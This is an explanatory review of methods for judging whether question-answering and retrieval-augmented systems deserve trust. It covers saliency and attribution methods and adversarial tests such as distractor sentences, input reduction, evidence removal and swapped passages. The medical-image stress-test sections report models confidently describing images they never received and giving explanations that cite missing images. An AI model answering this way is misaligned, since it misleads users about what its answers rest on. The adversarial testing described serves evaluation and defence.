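# Using explanations and adversarial tests to assess whether a question-answering system can be trusted

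## What a question-answering system is and what it means to trust one

A question-answering (QA) system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, whereas a search engine returns a list of documents. QA systems range from small research models that copy a few words from a paragraph to commercial assistants that search the web and write several paragraphs with links to sources. These systems can be wrong without any outward sign. They can also reach a right answer through an unsound shortcut, which is harder to notice because the fault only shows when the shortcut fails on a later question. Researchers have built two kinds of tools to find such faults. Explanation methods identify what an answer depended on, and adversarial tests change the input to see whether the answer holds.

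### Kinds of system, and the path to an answer

Much of the research on question-answering systems concerns extractive systems, which receive a question and a paragraph and return a span, a run of consecutive words copied from that paragraph. The best-known collection for training and testing them is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, point out that each SQuAD answer is guaranteed to be somewhere in the paragraph. A multiple-choice system selects from a fixed list of options, and an abstractive system writes the answer in its own wording. Other systems answer from a table or an image, where the difficulty is finding the right cell or region and often counting or comparing what is there. The context is the material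 that accompanies the question, such as a paragraph, table or image.

In all of these cases somebody has supplied the context in advance. Open-domain systems have to find it. Fang, Puerto and Gurevych (2023), in *UKP-SQuARE*, a paper on teaching the subject, divide such a system into a retriever, which fetches passages, and a reader, which gets the answer from them. When the reader is a language model that writes its answer from the fetched passages, the design goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A web-search assistant is a RAG system that searches the open web and usually attaches citations. On the way from question to cited answer, something can go wrong at every step:

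1. A person types a question. It may be ambiguous or rest on a false premise, and a system that rewrites it as a search query may drop a qualifier such as a year.
2. The retriever searches a collection and returns the top passages. It may miss the relevant document, and the collection may itself be out of date or contain text that someone planted.
3. The model processes the question and the passages. It may draw on the wrong passage, or bypass the passages and answer from parametric knowledge, which is whatever its training left in its weights.
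4. The model produces an answer. It may do so even when the passages contain none.
5. The system attaches citations. A cited page may fail to support the sentence, or may support it without having played any part in producing it.

Fang and colleagues give an example of a failure at the retrieval step. Given a question about when Barack Obama's inauguration took place, a retriever that matches keywords (the standard BM25 method) returned a passage that contained all the keywords but not the answer. A retriever that compares passages by meaning found the right document. However good the reader, the keyword retriever would have given it an irrelevant passage. A wrong final answer doesn't show which of the five steps failed. Even a correct answer doesn't show that retrieval worked, because the model may have memorised the date.

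### Trust and trustworthiness

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes whether people rely on a system from whether they should. It defines trust as an attitude of the user, who perceives the model as able to keep some commitment and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Trust in this sense requires risk, so an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure it. Trustworthiness is a property of the model relative to a stated commitment, which the paper calls a contract. A model is trustworthy to contract C if it is capable of maintaining C.

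Whether a QA system is trustworthy depends on what it is trusted to do, so anyone assessing one needs to write down that contract first. For example, the contract for an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave might be that every answer follows from the current staff handbook, and that the assistant declines to answer when the handbook doesn't cover the question. The same assistant could keep that contract perfectly and still be useless under a broader contract to give correct advice on employment law.

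A user can trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it, and they define causation by intervention. Trust is warranted if changing the model's real ability to fulfil the contract would change the user's trust. If a user trusts a model because its interface looks expensive, making the model worse wouldn't change that trust, so it is unwarranted, even if the model is good and never fails the user. A neat row of citations could plausibly have the same effect. Researchers can test for warranted trust by measuring how much people trust the system, secretly handicapping the model or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

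Trusting a system more than it deserves leads people to misuse it, and trusting it too little leads them to leave a good tool unused. The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) treats matching trust to the system's capabilities as the protection against both errors. An assessment that lowers people's trust in a poor system has therefore succeeded, even though the literature often gives "increasing user trust" as the purpose of explanations.

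Jacovi and colleagues trace warranted trust to two sources, which correspond fairly closely to explanation methods and adversarial tests. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning process: the user understands how the model reached its answer, and the process matches what the user thinks a proper one would be. Explanation methods are meant to provide this understanding, but they do so only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the answer depended on. Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Adversarial tests add to this record. But extrinsic trust is essentially trust in the evaluation, and a badly designed test can pass a model that would later break its contract in use.

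### Two questions, two tools, two kinds of fault

Most contracts for QA systems reduce to some version of two requirements. The first is that the answer rests on the right evidence. The second is that the system fails safely, meaning that when the evidence is missing, misleading or hostile, it declines to answer or keeps to the correct answer instead of confidently giving a wrong one. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, the leave assistant might use the correct handbook page whenever there is one but invent a rule whenever there isn't.

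An explanation method is any procedure that gives an account of what produced a particular answer. The account can be a set of scores over the input words, a path through a network of facts, or reasons written out by the model. An adversarial test alters the question, the evidence or the document collection to make the system fail, while the correct response remains known. Such tests can expose a system that changes its answer when it shouldn't or keeps the same answer when it should change it.

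A question-answering system is overstable when it keeps an answer that a change to the input should have altered, or when it mistakes similar-looking text for the evidence. Jia and Liang used a paragraph stating that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a model correctly answered Elway. They then added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model answered Jeff Dean. This is overstability even though the answer changed, because altering the age, the event and its number made too little difference to how well the sentence seemed to fit the question.

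A system is oversensitive if it changes its answer in response to an edit that should not matter. Fang and colleagues show a case in which replacing one full stop with an unrelated token changed the answer. The two faults need separate tests, and fixing one may worsen the other, because a model trained to ignore small edits may also ignore those that reverse a sentence's meaning.

### Why ordinary test accuracy is not enough

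The usual way to evaluate a QA model is to run it on questions that it did not see in training and take the average score. Jia and Liang write this as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{(p,q,a)\in D_{\text{test}}} v((p,q,a), f)$$

where $f$ is the model, $p$ the paragraph, $q$ the question, $a$ the true answer and $v$ the F1 score, a measure of word overlap between the true answer and the model's. Nothing in the sum registers which part of $p$ the answer depended on. If the sentence sharing most words with the question usually contains the answer, then a model that merely matches words will score well. When they wrote, the best system on SQuAD had an F1 score of 84.7% against 91.2% for humans, which looks like near-human reading. Then they added distracting sentences to the paragraphs, and the average over sixteen published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. These are models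 from 2017, and the figures are no guide to how a current system would score. They do establish that a high average and a heavy reliance on surface matching can coexist.

The average also doesn't measure whether a model fails safely. Every question in that version of SQuAD has an answer in its paragraph, so a model that never declines to answer loses no points for it. The score could distinguish such a model from one that declines when it should only if the dataset included questions without answers.

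Jacovi and colleagues reach a related conclusion by comparing two models that are both right half the time on a yes-or-no task. One guesses at random, while the other is reliably better on some types of case than on others, and an explanation shows which types. Only the second model gives users grounds for trusting particular answers. People who ask for a correct model therefore partly want a way to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, which average accuracy alone cannot provide.

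A test set can still support trust in a contract, on their account, if its examples represent the cases the contract covers, those cases do not change much over time, and a good score implies that the system can keep the contract. An ordinary test set may meet these conditions for the contract "answers questions of this sort well on average". Resisting distractors, or declining to answer when the evidence is absent, requires a test set designed for that contract.

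### UKP-SQuARE v2: both tools side by side

In 2022 the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing (UKP) Lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt put explanation methods and adversarial attacks into one web platform for comparing QA models, described in *UKP-SQuARE v2* (Sachdeva, Puerto and colleagues, 2022). Users could upload a model, ask it a question, and click one button to explain the output or another to attack it. An earlier toolkit, *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), was released with live demonstrations, but the AllenNLP website offered explanations and attacks for only two older QA models and did not let users add their own.

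One of the two forms of explanation was the saliency map, which colours each word of the input according to its estimated importance for the answer. The platform could show the maps of up to three models side by side. In one comparison, a BERT model and a smaller model called MiniLM both answered correctly, but BERT's map highlighted the relevant keyword "races", while MiniLM's highlighted words unrelated to the answer. Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that only the BERT model was right for the right reasons. A single pair of maps is weak evidence for that conclusion, and they themselves advise scepticism in their statement of limitations because such maps do not explain how or why a model produces its output.

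Graph explanations were available for one model, QA-GNN, which answers questions using a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which relations link entities. For a question about crabs, the display showed a path from "crab" through "sea" to the answer, "saltwater". Sachdeva and colleagues consider such paths more user-friendly than saliency maps. A year later, Fang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, were more cautious. They wrote that the path usually contains many irrelevant nodes and links, which can obscure the actual reasoning, and that someone has to clean it up before interpreting it.

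The attacks worked only on extractive models. HotFlip replaces important words to change the answer. Input reduction deletes unimportant words from the question as long as the answer stays the same. A sub-span attack replaces the context with its highest-scoring stretch of words, and a top-k attack does the same with its highest-scoring words, which need not be adjacent. All four attacks start from saliency scores, so they overlap with explanation methods. The sub-span attack began as an explanation method in earlier work by other researchers.

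In the paper's most instructive case, the sub-span attack removed every mention of Super Bowl 50 from the context of a question about that event, and the model still returned the correct answer. Sachdeva and colleagues argue that a robust model should have reported that it did not have enough information. The case bears on both questions, because the answer did not depend on a fact it needed, and the system did not decline to answer when that fact was gone. Assuming that the context concerns the event in the question is reasonable if a person always selects the paragraph, but much less so if a retriever does, because a retriever can easily return a passage about the wrong year.

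The paper offers case studies as evidence but does not measure whether the platform helps people choose better models. Fang and colleagues later surveyed seven students who had used the platform in a course. The paper's examples come from small models whose weights anyone can download.

The software is also out of date. The German Research Foundation's project record, *UKP-SQuARE*, now lists the project as completed, with funding from 2021 to 2025. In June 2026, the *square-core* entry in the software index Ecosyste.ms dated the last code change to almost two years earlier, and the model server still required a 2022 version of the PyTorch library. UKP Lab's *square core* page still advertised the public demonstration in November 2025, but that does not establish that the demonstration works. Anyone who wants to use the platform now will probably have to install it locally and spend time dealing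 with outdated dependencies. AllenNLP is no safer a choice, because its maintainers promised bug fixes only until December 2022.

### What each level of access allows

The tests an assessor can run depend on how much of the system they can inspect. The saliency maps and attacks in AllenNLP Interpret use gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each input word would affect the output, and computing gradients requires the model's weights. Jia and Liang's attacks require less access. One searches for a distracting string of words using the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Another tries a handful of prepared sentences and needs only the model's answers, and a third adds a prepared sentence without querying the model.

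Each level of access in the table normally also allows the tests in the rows below it. But downloading a model's weights does not give access to the retriever and search index used with the model in a commercial product.

| Access | What the assessor can see or change | Tests this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | All internal values, including gradients | Gradient-based saliency maps, HotFlip, gradient-guided input reduction and sub-span attacks |
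| Output probabilities | The input, and the probability of each possible answer | Deleting words and measuring the drop in probability; automated search for distracting text; comparing confidence with accuracy |
| API only (a programming interface that returns text) | The question and, if the provider permits, the context | Removing, swapping or contradicting passages; adding distractors; large batches of reworded or unanswerable questions |
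| Public web page only | The question, the displayed answer and its links | Small sets of reworded, unanswerable or false-premise questions; opening the cited sources; repeating questions over time |

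## Testing whether the answer depends on the evidence by removing or changing it

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a piece of evidence is to remove the evidence and ask again. If the system's accuracy doesn't drop, it didn't need the evidence. The assessor can then supply evidence for a different answer and see whether the system switches to it.

### The procedure

1. For each question, write down the evidence that the answer should need. For the leave assistant, this might be the handbook sentence that gives the number of days. Someone who knows the subject should check that the rest of the input doesn't give the answer away.
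2. Run the system on the intact input and record its accuracy.
3. Remove the evidence, leave everything else as it was, and run the system again.
4. Compare the new accuracy with the intact score and with what guessing would achieve.
5. Replace the evidence with a version that supports a different answer. Record whether the system gives the new answer, keeps the old one, or does something else.

If average accuracy falls ten points when the image is removed, the system could have lost ten correct answers in every hundred, or lost twenty-five and gained fifteen. To distinguish these cases, *JMed48k* (2026), which covers Japanese medical licensing exams, sorts questions into four groups: right with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times.

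The guessing rate matters too. Suppose a system scores 65% on yes-or-no questions with the evidence and 50% without it. It has kept 77% of its accuracy, which looks bad, but a coin would also score 50%, so the system has lost everything the evidence gave it. Subtracting the guessing rate $c$ from both scores avoids this mistake:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - c}{A_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

An $R$ of 0 means that removal reduced the system to guessing, and an $R$ of 1 means that removal made no difference.

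A system without evidence may default to one answer, so its guessing rate isn't always one divided by the number of options. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which tests models on CT and MRI scans, the medical model MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" without the scans, so it scored very well on normal cases and very poorly on abnormal ones. Two small models in *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) scored 21.9% without images, below the 25% expected from random guessing, apparently because they defaulted to one answer position. An assessor should therefore break the scores down by correct answer, and set $c$ to the score of the best constant answer if that is higher than random guessing.

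### Partial-input baselines

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on versions of five popular datasets in which either the question or the passage carried no information. They made the question useless by pairing each passage and its answer with a random question. They made the passage useless by randomising it, and where the answer had to come from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among random words.

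On some datasets, models often answered correctly without needing both the passage and the question. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads twenty sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the next one. Models given only the sentence with the missing word scored 55.7% on verbs and 56.9% on prepositions, slightly more than the 52.5% and 55.2% scored by models that also read the preceding twenty. On 14 of the 20 artificial tasks in the bAbI dataset, models given the passage but no usable question were right more than half the time.

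SQuAD did much better. The F1 score fell from 79.1% to 4.0% without the passage and to 14.8% without the question, and Kaushik and Lipton praised the dataset's design. Yet Jia and Liang had found a year earlier that models trained on SQuAD relied heavily on matching words between the question and the passage. Removing either input cannot reveal this shortcut because it needs both, so a low partial-input score rules out only shortcuts that use one input alone.

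Kaushik and Lipton trained new models on the stripped data, so their results describe the datasets. They show what score a system could reach without reading, but not whether any particular system reached its score that way. Assessing an existing system requires stripping its input at test time.

### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, did this one word at a time. They left the SQuAD paragraph whole and shortened the question. The importance $I$ of a word $w$ is the fall in the model's probability for its original answer $a$ when that word is missing from the question $q$:

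$$I(w) = P(a \text{ given } q) - P(a \text{ given } q \text{ without } w)$$

Computing this exactly takes one run of the model per word, so they approximated it with gradients. The procedure deletes the least important word, recalculates, and repeats as long as the answer stays the same. They explored several deletions at each step to find the shortest possible question. Deleting words in order of importance can also test the importance scores themselves, as the next section discusses.

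The reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.27 words. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" remained, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Over the whole dataset, the model's confidence fell only slightly, while crowd workers' F1 score fell from 80.58% on the original questions to 31.72% on the reduced ones.

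One-word questions like "did" don't appear in normal training data, so it is unclear what a model's answer to one shows. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, since training never required the model to be unsure about meaningless input. Early deletions are better evidence about a system because they can leave a question close to normal English. In one example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph named the practice sites of both teams. The first word removed was "Broncos". The remaining question was almost normal English and no longer had a single answer, but the model's confidence hardly changed.

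Feng and colleagues also lessened the fault by training the model to be uncertain about reduced questions. The average length of reduced questions rose to 4.97 words, and accuracy on normal questions rose from 77.41% to 78.03%. Training on randomly shortened questions did not help.

### The health AI stress tests

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) tested large commercial models by both removing and replacing evidence. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, along with the weaker DeepSeek-VL2. The multiple-choice questions come from two benchmarks named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA, and each question pairs a short clinical description with one or more images. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after each change.

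| Model | NEJM, image removed | JAMA, image removed | 175 image-dependent questions, image removed | 40 questions, image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 66.3 → 37.7 | 83.3 → 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 → 65.0 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 80.8 → 47.5 |
| o3 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 76.7 → 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 → 66.5 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 58.9 → 33.7 | 71.7 → 37.5 |
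| GPT-4o | 66.9 → 37.3 | 69.9 → 68.9 | 46.3 → 3.4 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

**Removing the image.** Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions can be solved from the text, so the small losses on JAMA when the image is removed do not indicate a fault. The procedure therefore starts by stating what evidence each question needs.

Gu and colleagues removed the images from 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without them. With five options, guessing would get about 35 right, but GPT-5 and o3 each got 66. On the chance-corrected measure above, GPT-5 kept 38% of its advantage over guessing. GPT-4o answered only 3.4% correctly because it usually declined to answer, which is the safer response even though it ranks last on accuracy.

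**Reordering the options.** Without the image, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly after the options were shuffled, and Gu and colleagues infer that models had learned answer positions. The evidence for this is thin, because o4-mini's score without the image did not change, and with the image GPT-5 answered eight more questions correctly after the same shuffling, which they think may be random variation.

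**Replacing the wrong options.** They then replaced one to four of the wrong options with options from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily from 37.7% to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, since options unrelated to a picture are easy to rule out. Some of these questions read only "What is the diagnosis?", so without the image a model has little but the options to go on. The fall to chance suggests that GPT-5's earlier success without the image depended on the particular set of options, either because it had memorised the question or because the options hinted at the answer.

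Another variant replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which a careful system should choose when the image is missing. GPT-5 instead gave the original correct answer more often, in 42.9% of cases. A system that ignores "Unknown" has four options left and a 25% chance of guessing correctly, so elimination alone would produce a gain of about five points. Gu and colleagues describe the gain as consistent across models, but their figures show o3 falling from 37.7% to 34.3%.

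For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. Accuracy fell by 24 to 34 points for every model in the table except GPT-4o. The researchers take this as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of pictures and answers, but the scores alone can't establish that. GPT-5 still chose the answer that matched the new image about half the time, far more often than chance, and the models made two kinds of error. When an image of porphyria replaced one of dermatomyositis, four of the five models still answered dermatomyositis, which fits the researchers' explanation. But when an image of a cerebral aneurysm replaced one of a Chiari malformation, all five answered Paget disease, which was neither the old answer nor the new one. That looks more like misreading an unfamiliar picture, and the researchers accept that the new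 images may differ in difficulty. Counting the two kinds of error separately would have shown how much each contributed.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. When Gu and colleagues read the explanations, they found correct answers justified by details of images the model had never received. In other cases, the model misread an image at the start and reinforced the error in later steps. An explanation that cites a missing image cannot be faithful, even if its medical reasoning is sound. Gu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and their illustrated example came from asking GPT-5 for its reasons after it had answered.

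They also average the tests into a single robustness score, which is hard to interpret because, when the image is removed, a model loses marks in one component if its accuracy falls and in another if its accuracy stays above chance.

### Newer models and other ways of removing the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) repeated the removal test with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks of images and video. Without any visual input, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio overstates how much the models could do without seeing, because it doesn't subtract the guessing rate and one of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. Another experiment avoided this problem by asking open questions, which offer no options to guess from. It asked 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray,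 without supplying the images. On average, the models tested confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time.

Researchers often screen a benchmark by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without comment. They suggest that the model uses hidden cues in the questions only when it proceeds as if there were an image, though they acknowledge that this is an inference. Even if that explanation is wrong, an assessor should remove the evidence without telling the model, as would happen if an upload failed.

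The result also depends on what replaces the evidence. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present when it was given no image. It declined 840 times when each X-ray was replaced with random noise, and 1,599 times when each was replaced with a photograph of a cat. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026), the models' average confidence was about 0.79 with no image or a black image, and 0.901 with a real medical image from the wrong case. This partly answers the worry about strange inputs, because a real scan from another patient is an ordinary input and the models were more confident with it. The equivalent for a text system is a normal passage from an unrelated document.

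### Knowledge, memorised tests and shortcuts

A system may answer correctly without the evidence for several reasons, and each needs its own control. The system may know the fact already, as people do when they answer a reading test from general knowledge. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) found that automated systems did significantly better than chance with little or none of the passage, and points to world knowledge as the reason. The system may also have seen the test question during training, or the wording of the question and options may reveal the answer.

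| Source of the correct answer | Extra control | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the fact | Ask for the fact in new words, without options | The answer stays right |
| Memorised test question | Write new, unpublished questions of the same kind | Accuracy without evidence is much lower on the new questions |
| Shortcut in the question or options | Train a small model without the evidence on part of the dataset and test it on the rest | The small model does much better than guessing |

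In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) isolated the effect of knowledge learned in training by using nanochat, a family of small language models whose training text is public. They searched this text for the answers to questions from SQuAD and from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. When the text did not contain the answer, a model with 1.9 billion parameters answered correctly without a passage only 0.8% of the time on Natural Questions and 1.5% on SQuAD. When the text did contain it, the figures were 19.6% and 11.4%. Even when given the right passage, models were more accurate on questions whose answers were in the training text, so knowledge from training also inflates scores on ordinary tests that supply the passage. This control is impossible when a company keeps its training data secret, but an assessor can approximate it by asking about private facts, such as the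 rules in an unpublished handbook.

The strongest evidence for shortcuts comes from Asadi and colleagues. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On the test questions, it outscored the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation because the test questions were held out and the base model came out a year before the benchmark.

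Asadi and colleagues also propose B-Clean, a way to clean existing benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on one of them and from 61.5% to 15.4% on another, MicroVQA. But the filter also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck, and it probably leaves too many questions whose text points to a wrong answer. MicroVQA has up to five options per question, so 15.4% is below the score expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute.

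If a system answers correctly after the evidence is removed, the evidence was unnecessary, but the system may still have used it when it was present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats matching answers with and without the image as an indirect sign of whether the model used the image, because the output alone cannot show this.

### Replacing the evidence

Replacing the evidence avoids several of these difficulties. The altered input looks normal, and the correct answer changes, so the system will not get it from old knowledge or a memorised test.

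In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed having people who know a dataset make small edits to its test examples by hand, usually changing the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. For the leave assistant, one might change "employees with two years of service" to "employees with five years of service" in the handbook and ask, with each version, whether someone with three years of service qualifies. A system that has learned only that such questions usually get a "yes" will be right on one version and wrong on the other, so the useful score is the share of sets in which the system answers every version correctly. Writing the edits takes expert time, which limits their number.

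Swapping names can be largely automated. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), by Longpre and colleagues, selects questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, then replaces every occurrence of that answer in the passage. *Mitigating Knowledge Conflicts in Language Model-Driven Question Answering* (2024) describes four kinds of these swaps. The basic one uses another answer of the same type from the dataset. The others use an alias of the same entity, an entity of a different type, or one chosen by its popularity. An alias is a useful control because it shouldn't change the substance of the answer.

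If $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the system keeps the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

$$M = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A system that always follows the passage has a ratio of 0. The ratio excludes all other responses, including refusals and remarks that the passage seems wrong, so an assessor should report those separately.

In a RAG system, the answer has to be swapped in every retrieved passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models tended to favour the original answer when only some passages had changed, and that 2–15% memorisation remained even when all of them had. In the paper's example of a faulty automatic swap, the model was asked which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving and given a passage with "Heartbreak Hotel" as the answer. A system may be right to reject such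 a passage, so someone should read a sample of the swaps before trusting the score.

More recent work indicates that the result also depends on the question. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) put a question to a model and followed it with the same claim, repeated $N$ times. They prove that enough repetition does not always change the answer. In the kind of model they analyse, the weight given to each earlier word depends on its distance through a fixed set of oscillating terms. Averaged over more and more identical copies of the claim, the effect settles to a constant, first in one layer and then in each layer above it, so the probabilities of the possible answers settle too. If they settle in favour of the original answer, further repetition will not overturn it, while for other questions a change becomes inevitable. The proof assumes an unlimited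 context window, but they report that experiments on real models agree with it. Repeating a claim adds no evidence, so this test differs somewhat from swapping a passage, but the finding is still a reason to test with questions from the system's own field instead of relying on a ratio measured elsewhere.

### When the system should follow the context

A low memorisation ratio suits some systems but not others. An assistant meant to answer from the current staff handbook should report the handbook's figure even when most employers offer something else. A system should also follow the retrieved page when the answer changes over time, because the page is likely to be newer than the model's training data. But a public health assistant that searches the open web should not repeat a false dosage merely because one page contains it. That assistant may be right to keep a well-established answer,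 because following the passage instead would make it easy to mislead with a planted document.

Many systems have to accept new information and also resist false claims, so a single instruction to trust the context or to ignore it won't work. The assessor can prepare one set of replacements with genuine updates from sources the system ought to believe, and another with false claims from sources it ought to doubt. The system should adopt the updates, but when given the false claims, it should keep the established answer or tell the user that the sources disagree.

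## Measuring which words and passages an answer depended on

Removing the evidence works well when the assessor already knows what evidence the answer should need, but with a RAG system that is often unclear. The leave assistant might retrieve ten handbook passages for one question, and its answer might depend on one of them, several together, or none. Input attribution takes an answer and scores each word or passage by how much it contributed. An assessor can use the scores to spot a suspicious dependence in one answer and then test for it across many questions.

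The scores explain a number, usually the probability that the model assigns to an answer. Wallace and colleagues use the answer the model gave, even when it is wrong, because they want to explain the model's own behaviour. For an answer of several sentences, the number can be the probability of the whole text or of a single sentence.

| Method | Access | Cost of explaining one answer with $n$ passages |
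|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one passage at a time | Output probabilities, or only the text of the answer | $n + 1$ runs |
| LIME and SHAP | Output probabilities | Many runs on altered copies of the input |
| Regression over passages (ContextCite) | Probability of a given answer | A few dozen runs |
| Gradient | Full weights | One gradient calculation |
| Integrated gradients | Full weights | Roughly 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
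| Attention weights | Internal values of the model | One run |
| Path in a knowledge graph | Internal values of a graph-based model | One run |

### Methods that rerun the system

Leaving out one passage at a time applies the calculation from input reduction to passages instead of words. The score of passage $i$ is the drop in $f$, the probability of the original answer, when that passage is removed. An assessor who can see only the answer text, not its probability, can record whether the answer changes. Language models often answer differently from one run to the next, so the assessor also needs to run the question several times with every passage included, to measure how much the answer varies when nothing is removed.

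LIME and SHAP remove many combinations of words or passages. LIME makes copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original. The coefficient for each word is its score. SHAP fits a similar model but chooses the weights so that the scores approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose someone adds the passages one by one in random order and notes how much $f$ rises when passage $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

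$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the full set of passages, and $S$ runs over every subset that lacks passage $i$. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so in practice SHAP evaluates only a sample of them.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted this approach to language models that write answers from a supplied context. Despite the name, the method doesn't rely on citations written by the model. It has four steps:

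1. Run the system, keep its answer, and split the context into sources, which can be sentences or whole passages.
2. Make a few dozen shortened contexts, each time leaving out a random selection of the sources.
3. For each shortened context, compute the probability $p$ that the model would give the original answer word for word.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts this probability from which sources were present.

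With $v_i = 1$ when source $i$ is present and $0$ when it is absent, the regression is

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

and the weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, which suits answers that depend on only a few sentences. That is why a few dozen runs can be enough even when the context has many more sentences than that.

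### Methods that look inside the model

A model converts each word into a vector of numbers, so a word's gradient is also a vector, and toolkits have to reduce it to a single score. Wallace and colleagues use the length of the gradient vector. Length is never negative, so the score doesn't show whether a word supported the answer or counted against it.

Gradients also fail when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although increasing $x$ from 0 is what raised the output. Similarly, when a QA model gives its answer a probability near 1, the gradient can be near zero for the words that made the probability so high.

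Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that carries no information, such as a row of empty word vectors. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness, so they depend on the baseline. If the baseline removes the question's words but keeps the image, the scores measure what the words added but not what the image contributed.

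Attention weights take less computation to obtain. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer updates its representation of a word using information from other words, and the attention weights set how much comes from each. A high weight on a passage doesn't establish that the passage affected the answer, because later layers may discard the information. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, studied a method that applies integrated gradients to the attention weights. It scores pairs of words, which suits question answering because the model has to match a question with a text. They improved the method by changing one layer's weights at a time, since the weights in higher layers depend on those below. They also mention a general worry about using integrated gradients for language, because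 the points between the baseline and the input don't correspond to real words.

A path displayed by a knowledge-graph system, such as the one from "crab" to "saltwater", exists in the graph whether or not the model used it. For models such as QA-GNN, the display typically follows the links with the highest attention weights, but a link can have a high weight without affecting the answer. An assessor can test the path by deleting one of its links and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model could reach it either through another path or without the graph.

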